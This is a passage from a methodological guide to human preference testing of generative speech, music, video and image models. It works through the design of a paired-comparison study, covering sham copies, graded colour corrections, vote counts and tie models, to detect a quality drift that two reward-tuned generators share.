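Each version in a MUSHRA trial is a copy of the reference, so any difference from the reference is damage. Generated speech has no such original. An actor could read the same sentence as a reference, but a generated voice that stressed a different word would lose points even if its reading was just as good. Listeners would also recognise the hidden reference by its phrasing, however natural the other voices sounded. For speech, it is therefore better to ask listeners which reading sounds more natural than to ask which is closer to the reference.

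Measurements of many human speakers can replace a single reference. *Reference-Based Prosody and Rhythm Evaluation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes typical ranges of pitch variation in human conversation. A single range for everyone wrongly flagged 21% of recordings of calm speech and 16% of recordings of excited speech. Separate ranges for different levels of excitement reduced both figures to about 10%. If much more than 10% of a generator's excited speech falls below the human range for excited speech, its voice is probably too flat, though listeners still have to judge whether that bothers them.

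Music is harder because a prompt such as "a tense cue for piano and strings" describes thousands of possible pieces. An evaluator can add human-made pieces of the same kind, but they may not be better than the generated ones. For *SymphonyGen* (2026), 32 people rated orchestral pieces from several generators and from a music dataset, and SymphonyGen's pieces had the highest average in seven of eight columns of results. Ordinary examples are useful for judging a generator's relative quality, but they don't show how good music can get.

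For video, an evaluator can start from camera footage. Wu and colleagues partly covered real videos with random noise and had their generator rebuild them, which kept the original movement but changed the fine detail. They did this to train a generator without favouring stillness, and it worked, with a dynamic degree of 84.7 after tuning. The same method could make a generated version of a real clip, and voters could compare the two on texture or colour. It couldn't test whether the generator makes things move too little, because the movement comes from the footage. Testing that requires new videos generated from captions of the footage.

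### What time adds

A voter can look back and forth between two pictures but has to hear two songs one after the other, and so compares the second with a memory of the first. MUSHRA listening tests reduce this problem by letting listeners switch between versions, which is practical for a ten-second castanet recording but not for two four-minute songs.

The order of the clips can also affect the choice. As a check, Li and colleagues had people choose between pairs of unaltered edits, and the first clip won 62% of votes. With only about 50 votes, the 95% interval runs from 48% to 74%, so there may have been no order effect. But if the effect is that large, and A would otherwise win 55% of votes against B, A would win 67% when it goes first and 43% when it goes second. If each goes first equally often, A's overall share is still 55%.

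A single vote also combines a viewer's judgments of different moments, which may favor different videos. When Wu and colleagues had annotators judge pairs of videos one second at a time, each video won at least one second in more than 60% of the pairs. An overall vote may depend on which moments the viewer remembers. Judging each second separately could also show when a drift appears, for example if skin turns smooth only while a face is moving.

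AI judges have trouble with length too. In the same study, OpenAI's o3 model agreed with people's choices on only 53% of five-second videos when it judged them whole, but on 71% when it judged each second separately and the researchers took the majority verdict.

Short clips can hide monotony, and most of the tests here used them: five seconds of video, ten seconds of piano, single phrases from a call centre. Audiobox Aesthetics takes only ten seconds of audio as input, so it can't penalise a piece for never developing. A narrator who gives every sentence the same falling intonation may sound calm at first but tedious after ten minutes.

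Such a fault is more noticeable in longer clips, but it still cancels out when both voices share it equally. Suppose monotony lowers a voice's log-odds of winning by 0.1 in a single sentence and by 0.9 in a ten-minute passage. If A and B are equally monotonous, A still wins 55% of votes against B at either length. Against a human reading that is equally good in every other way, A's share falls from 48% for the sentence to 29% for the passage.

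An evaluator can have some listeners compare A with the human reading on one sentence, and have others compare them on the whole passage. Long recordings tire people whoever is speaking, but that fatigue affects both readings. If listeners prefer the human reading by a wider margin on the whole passage, something in A's voice is getting harder to listen to.

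## A study design worked through with numbers

An evaluator has to decide whether reward tuning harmed two image generators, A and B. Both make pictures with stronger colours than photographs with the same captions, but the evaluator does not yet know whether people mind, or how many votes it will take to find out.

The latent qualities are the same as before. Without the drift, A's quality would be 1.0 and B's would be 0.8, and the drift lowers each by 0.9. A's untuned checkpoint has a quality of 0 and photographs average 1.2, both without the drift. This example uses excess colour as the suspected drift because an editor can remove colour from a picture without inventing anything. Both generators' pictures have 9 more units of chroma than photographs, and each extra unit lowers quality by 0.1.

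| Comparison | Share for the first picture if the colour costs nothing | Share if it costs 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 55% |
| A against its untuned checkpoint | 73% | 52% |
| A against photographs | 45% | 25% |
| Corrected copy of A against A | 50% | 71% |

The colour lowers A's share by about 20 points against both the checkpoint and the photographs, but the evaluator can't detect that drop because each comparison gives only one share. A share of 52% against the checkpoint could come from a generator that gained 1.0 from tuning and lost 0.9 to garish colour, or from one that gained 0.1 and lost nothing. The result against photographs is just as ambiguous. To know what share to expect without the drift, the evaluator would need a version of A that never had it.

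The corrected copy is nearly that version. It differs from A only in colour, so if people don't care about the colour, their votes should split 50/50, and the evaluator knows this figure before anyone votes.

### How many votes

Let p be the share the evaluator expects. For an 80% chance of distinguishing it from an even split, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of votes is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

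The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 780 votes, while telling 71% from 50% takes about 42. Comparing A with B therefore takes far more votes than the vote on the corrected copy, and it still can't reveal the drift they share.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a simpler formula for the number of votes needed for a 90% chance of detection, 2.63 / (p − 0.5)², where p is the true share of votes for one side. It suggests estimating p from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In the paper's example, one side wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, so the full study needs about 731. But with 50 votes, the 95% interval for p runs from 42% to 70%. If p is 60%, 263 votes are enough, and if it is 52%, the study needs nearly 6,600. A pilot is useful for finding confusing instructions, but the evaluator should base the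 vote count on the smallest effect worth acting on.

### When one person votes many times

The formula assumes independent votes. Someone who dislikes strong colour will probably vote against it every time, so that person's twentieth vote adds less information than the first. If each person casts m votes in a comparison and the correlation between them is ρ, the evaluator has to multiply the count by

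1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 votes each and a correlation of 0.05, this is 1.95, which nearly doubles the count.

| What the evaluator wants to establish | Independent votes | 20 votes per person, correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| A share of 55% is above 50% | 780 | 1,520 |
| A share of 71% is above 50% | 42 | 82 |
| A share of 71% is above 55% | 72 | 140 |
| A share of 50% is between 45% and 55% | 860 | 1,670 |

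Ignoring the correlation makes weak results look strong. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled existing ratings of text, including social media comments rated in batches of 20. On several measures, 500 ratings seemed enough to distinguish a good model from a slightly worse one, but 2,500 were needed when the analysis kept each batch and its raters together.

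Eighty-two votes at 20 per person would come from only four or five people, who might happen to have similar tastes. In simulations by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, estimates could be very inaccurate with fewer than 20 observers. It would be better for each person to spread their 20 votes evenly over five comparisons. Each person would then contribute only four votes to each comparison, and the multiplier would fall to 1.15.

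Votes on the same pair of pictures are correlated too. Lee found that this made almost no difference in Chatbot Arena, where people write their own prompts and rarely repeat one. A planned study reuses its prompts, so the evaluator should use many of them and collect few votes on each. This is practical here because software can correct the colour of a thousand pictures as easily as ten.

### Sham copies and graded corrections

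A sham copy goes through the same editing software as the corrected copy, but its colours stay unchanged. The evaluator pairs the corrected copy with the sham copy instead of the untouched picture, so any damage from opening and saving the file affects both and cancels out. A separate vote between sham copies and untouched pictures checks for this damage, and should split evenly if there is none.

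The evaluator should also correct the colour by several different amounts. Removing all 9 units of excess chroma gives 71% under three quite different accounts of what people want:

| Chroma removed | Every unit too many or too few costs 0.1 | The top 3 units cost 0.3 each, the other 6 nothing, and a shortfall 0.1 per unit | Less colour is always better, by 0.1 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 57% | 71% | 57% |
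| 6 units | 65% | 71% | 65% |
| 9 units | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| 12 units | 65% | 65% | 77% |

In the second case, the developer could fix the problem by removing a third of the excess. In the third case, people like muted pictures, and the result is of little use for working out what tuning did wrong.

Work on language models provides a precedent. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, checked the method by comparing two samples from one unchanged model, which should show no difference. Kaplan then trained models on medical advice, varying the proportion that was harmful. To AI judges, one model that reasons before answering seemed unaffected until 90% of the advice was harmful. Its response wasn't proportional to the share of harmful advice, and people's response to colour may also be disproportionate.

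To check whether voters can detect anything, the evaluator can push some photographs to a garish level of colour and pair them with sham copies of the same photographs. If the garish versions win half the votes, an even split elsewhere in the study means little. *Disposition Drift* adapts its method from *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), which tested shortcuts that make a model cheaper to run. Before its main run, that earlier study recorded predictions for two known losses of quality. An AI judge detected both and put them in the right order, but they were about twice as large as predicted. A known change can therefore show that a test works without showing how large the effect will be on other material.

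### Dividing the votes

Researchers have developed efficient ways to choose which pairs to compare when ranking many items. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated five conditions, with 75% of viewers preferring each one to the next best. For the same number of votes, comparing only neighbouring conditions in the ranking gave steadier estimates than comparing all ten pairs, with similar accuracy. They found that scores become unreliable when one side wins more than about 91% of votes.

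For the graded corrections, it is better to pair every strength with the sham copy than to follow that advice. None of them should win more than about 77% of votes against the sham copy, well below that limit, and distinguishing one strength from the next would take about 350 independent votes.

Adaptive methods choose each new pair using the votes so far. *Evaluation of Sampling Algorithms for a Pairwise Subjective Assessment Methodology* (Mohammadi and Ascenso, 2023) tested several on existing votes about distorted images and videos. With 10% of the comparisons in a full design, most adaptive methods produced scores that correlated above 0.9 with the full results. But a correlation stays the same if every score falls by the same amount, so it can't show whether a method would catch a shared drift. An adaptive method would also tend to collect more votes on close contests, such as A against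 B. The evaluator should instead give each comparison a fixed number of votes.

Lee's analysis also supports a simple way to divide votes among types of prompt. No scheme does substantially better than giving each type votes in proportion to its share of the prompts when the preference is spread over many types. If a few types account for most of the preference, as they would with a drift confined to skin, it helps to screen all the types briefly and then concentrate on those few. The evaluator should then use new votes for the final estimate, because the types that looked worst in screening probably looked that way partly by chance.

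### The procedure in order

1. Fix the question. The evaluator chooses between preference and realism, or recruits separate voters for each, and writes down the number of votes and the decision rule.
2. Choose the stimuli. The evaluator collects 1,000 captioned photographs on the subjects that users ask for. A, B and A's checkpoint make one picture from each caption, and the evaluator keeps the first result, not the best.
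3. Make the edited versions, including sham copies, the four strengths of correction and the garish photographs. All files have the same size and format.
4. Randomise which picture is on the left, the order of the pairs and who sees which pairs. Nobody should see the same scene in two different pairs, because they would soon realise that only the colour changes.
5. Ask each person to pick a picture and then say whether each one is good enough to use. If neither is, the pair counts as "both are bad".
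6. Run every comparison in the same weeks. When Chen and colleagues allowed for events that affected all chatbot votes in the same week, the standard error of their main estimate rose from 0.07 to 0.18 points a month.
7. Fit one model to all the choices, with the photographs' average set to zero.
8. Report each generator's distance from the photographs, with its margin of error, alongside the raw shares.

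The main study has five comparisons with 1,000 votes each: A's fully corrected copies against their sham copies, the same for B, A's sham copies against untouched pictures, A against its checkpoint, and A against photographs. If 250 people cast 20 votes each, four per comparison, the study meets even the most demanding requirement in the vote table. Another 50 people can cast a total of 200 votes on each of five smaller comparisons: the three other strengths of correction, the garish photographs, and A's fully corrected copies against photographs. That makes 6,000 votes from 300 people.

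In the fitted model, A should come out at about −1.1, its fully corrected copy at −0.2, its checkpoint at −1.2 and B at −1.3. This plan has no direct votes between B and either A or the photographs, so the evaluator has to add one such comparison to place B. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that researchers can combine two paired-comparison studies only if they have at least one item in common. Reusing some of the photographs in next year's study would meet that condition.

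### Ties and rejections in the model

The order of the pictures is easy to include in the model. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, describes a term that chess analysts add to the log-odds for the advantage of playing white. The same term can represent a preference for the picture on the left, and the sham pairs are good for measuring it.

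Ties are less helpful. Roger Davidson's model of 1970 adds a tie to the Bradley–Terry model:

probability of a tie = νe^((a + b)/2) / (e^a + e^b + νe^((a + b)/2))

Here ν (nu) sets how common ties are in general. If a drift lowers a and b by the same amount, every term shrinks by the same factor and the probability doesn't change. With ν at 1, A and B tie 33% of the time with or without the drift. So the rate of ordinary ties, like the votes that pick a winner, can't be used to detect a shared drift.

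Glickman's model lets the tie rate depend on the average strength of the two sides, because strong chess players draw more often. An evaluator could reverse this and make rejections more common as average quality falls. As with ratings, the evaluator would still need some pictures without the drift to distinguish a general fall in quality from voters' general tendency to reject.

A single tie setting for all pairs may also fit the votes badly. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, found errors above 10% when they fitted the standard tie models to Chatbot Arena votes. Letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs reduced the errors about a hundredfold. Their free software, leaderbot, can fit models that allow this variation.

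A tie also doesn't reliably mean equal quality. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of arena votes in which 30–40% were draws. Draws were more common on very easy questions but had little to do with how close the two models' ratings were. These are good reasons to require a choice and analyse the acceptability answers separately. If the evaluator does offer a tie button, the sham pairs show how often people use it when there is no real difference between the options.

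### A decision rule set in advance

The evaluator first decides on the smallest effect worth acting on. Suppose it is a 55% share for the fully corrected copy against the sham copy. The rule for each generator could then be:

- The colour does harm if the 95% interval for the corrected copy's share is entirely above 55%.
- The colour does no harm worth fixing if the 90% interval is entirely between 45% and 55%.
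- People like the extra colour if the 95% interval is entirely below 45%.
- Any other result is inconclusive, and the evaluator reports the interval.

The study has to be large to meet the second condition, because failing to find a difference in 42 votes doesn't show that there is none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* also treats two versions as equivalent only if the 90% interval is within limits chosen beforehand. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit.

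In the example, A's corrected copy should win about 71%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 74%. That counts as harm, and B's result should be the same. Whether tuning did harm overall is a separate question, which the checkpoint answers:

| Corrected copy against sham copy | A against its checkpoint | What the evaluator recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected copy wins | A wins or is about equal | Keep the tuning and fix the colour |
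| Corrected copy wins | Checkpoint wins | Go back to the checkpoint until the colour is fixed |
| No difference worth fixing | A wins | Leave the generator alone |
| No difference worth fixing | Checkpoint wins | Look for some other fault |
| Sham copy wins | Any result | Decide whether the generator is meant to please or to look real |

A's share of 52% against its checkpoint would have a 95% interval from about 49% to 56%. This rules out any serious overall loss, so the evaluator would recommend keeping the tuning and fixing the colour. Fixing the colour should raise A's share to 73%.

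An evaluator who tests several drifts needs a stricter threshold for each. With three harmless drifts, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by three. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes corrections for multiple tests. It can also resample whole groups of related results, which an evaluator should do when calculating margins of error if each person votes several times.

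### What can go wrong

| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The editing software damages the pictures | Sham copies lose to untouched pictures |
| Voters are careless, or their screens hide the colour | Garish photographs win about half their votes |
| The correction dulls colours that the prompt asked for | Corrected copies do worse on prompts that name a colour |
| People generally like muted pictures | The 12-unit correction beats the sham copy by more than the 9-unit one |
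| A single quality scale doesn't fit | The results of three linked comparisons don't add up |
| People have opposite tastes | Many people give the same answer every time, but the total is close to even |

Votes between A's corrected copy and photographs test the quality scale. The corrected copy beats A by 0.9 in log-odds, and A trails photographs by 1.1, so the corrected copy should trail photographs by 0.2 and win 45% of these votes. If it wins only 30%, something counts against it in comparisons with photographs but not in comparisons with A. Cattelan notes that such inconsistencies can arise when different aspects of the items decide different comparisons.

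Opposite tastes are more dangerous because they can cancel out and satisfy the rule for "no harm". Suppose half the voters choose the corrected copy 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. The total is 50%, and with 1,000 votes the 90% interval still fits between 45% and 55%. But about 41% of people would give the same answer in all four of their votes, compared with about 13% if everyone chose at random. The evaluator should check how many people did so before calling the colour harmless.

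For the same reason, the evaluator should be slow to discard unusual voters. Someone who always prefers vivid pictures may still be voting carefully. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's software flags people whose answers are improbable given everyone else's. In their example, it flagged one of 18 observers, but they kept that observer's answers after finding that the person mostly agreed with the others.

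Replacing the voters with an AI judge would make the study cheaper but add a risk. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change, unless the change affects only things the judge can't detect. The votes of a judge that ignores colour would split evenly between the corrected and sham copies, and the evaluator would conclude that the drift was harmless. The evaluator could detect this problem from the garish photographs, where the judge's votes would also split evenly.

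Showing the corrected copy beside a picture that differs only in colour draws attention to the colour, so the comparison can also exaggerate how much people mind it. To check this, the evaluator can show other people just one picture each and ask whether it is good enough to use. Suppose 10% of voters would reject both A's and B's pictures if neither had the drift, and reactions vary as in the earlier rejection example. Then about 60% of people should reject A's sham copy and 28% should reject its corrected copy. Around 35 people per version would be enough to detect that difference. If the two rejection rates are about equal in a much larger group, people mind the colour mainly when they can see the alternative.
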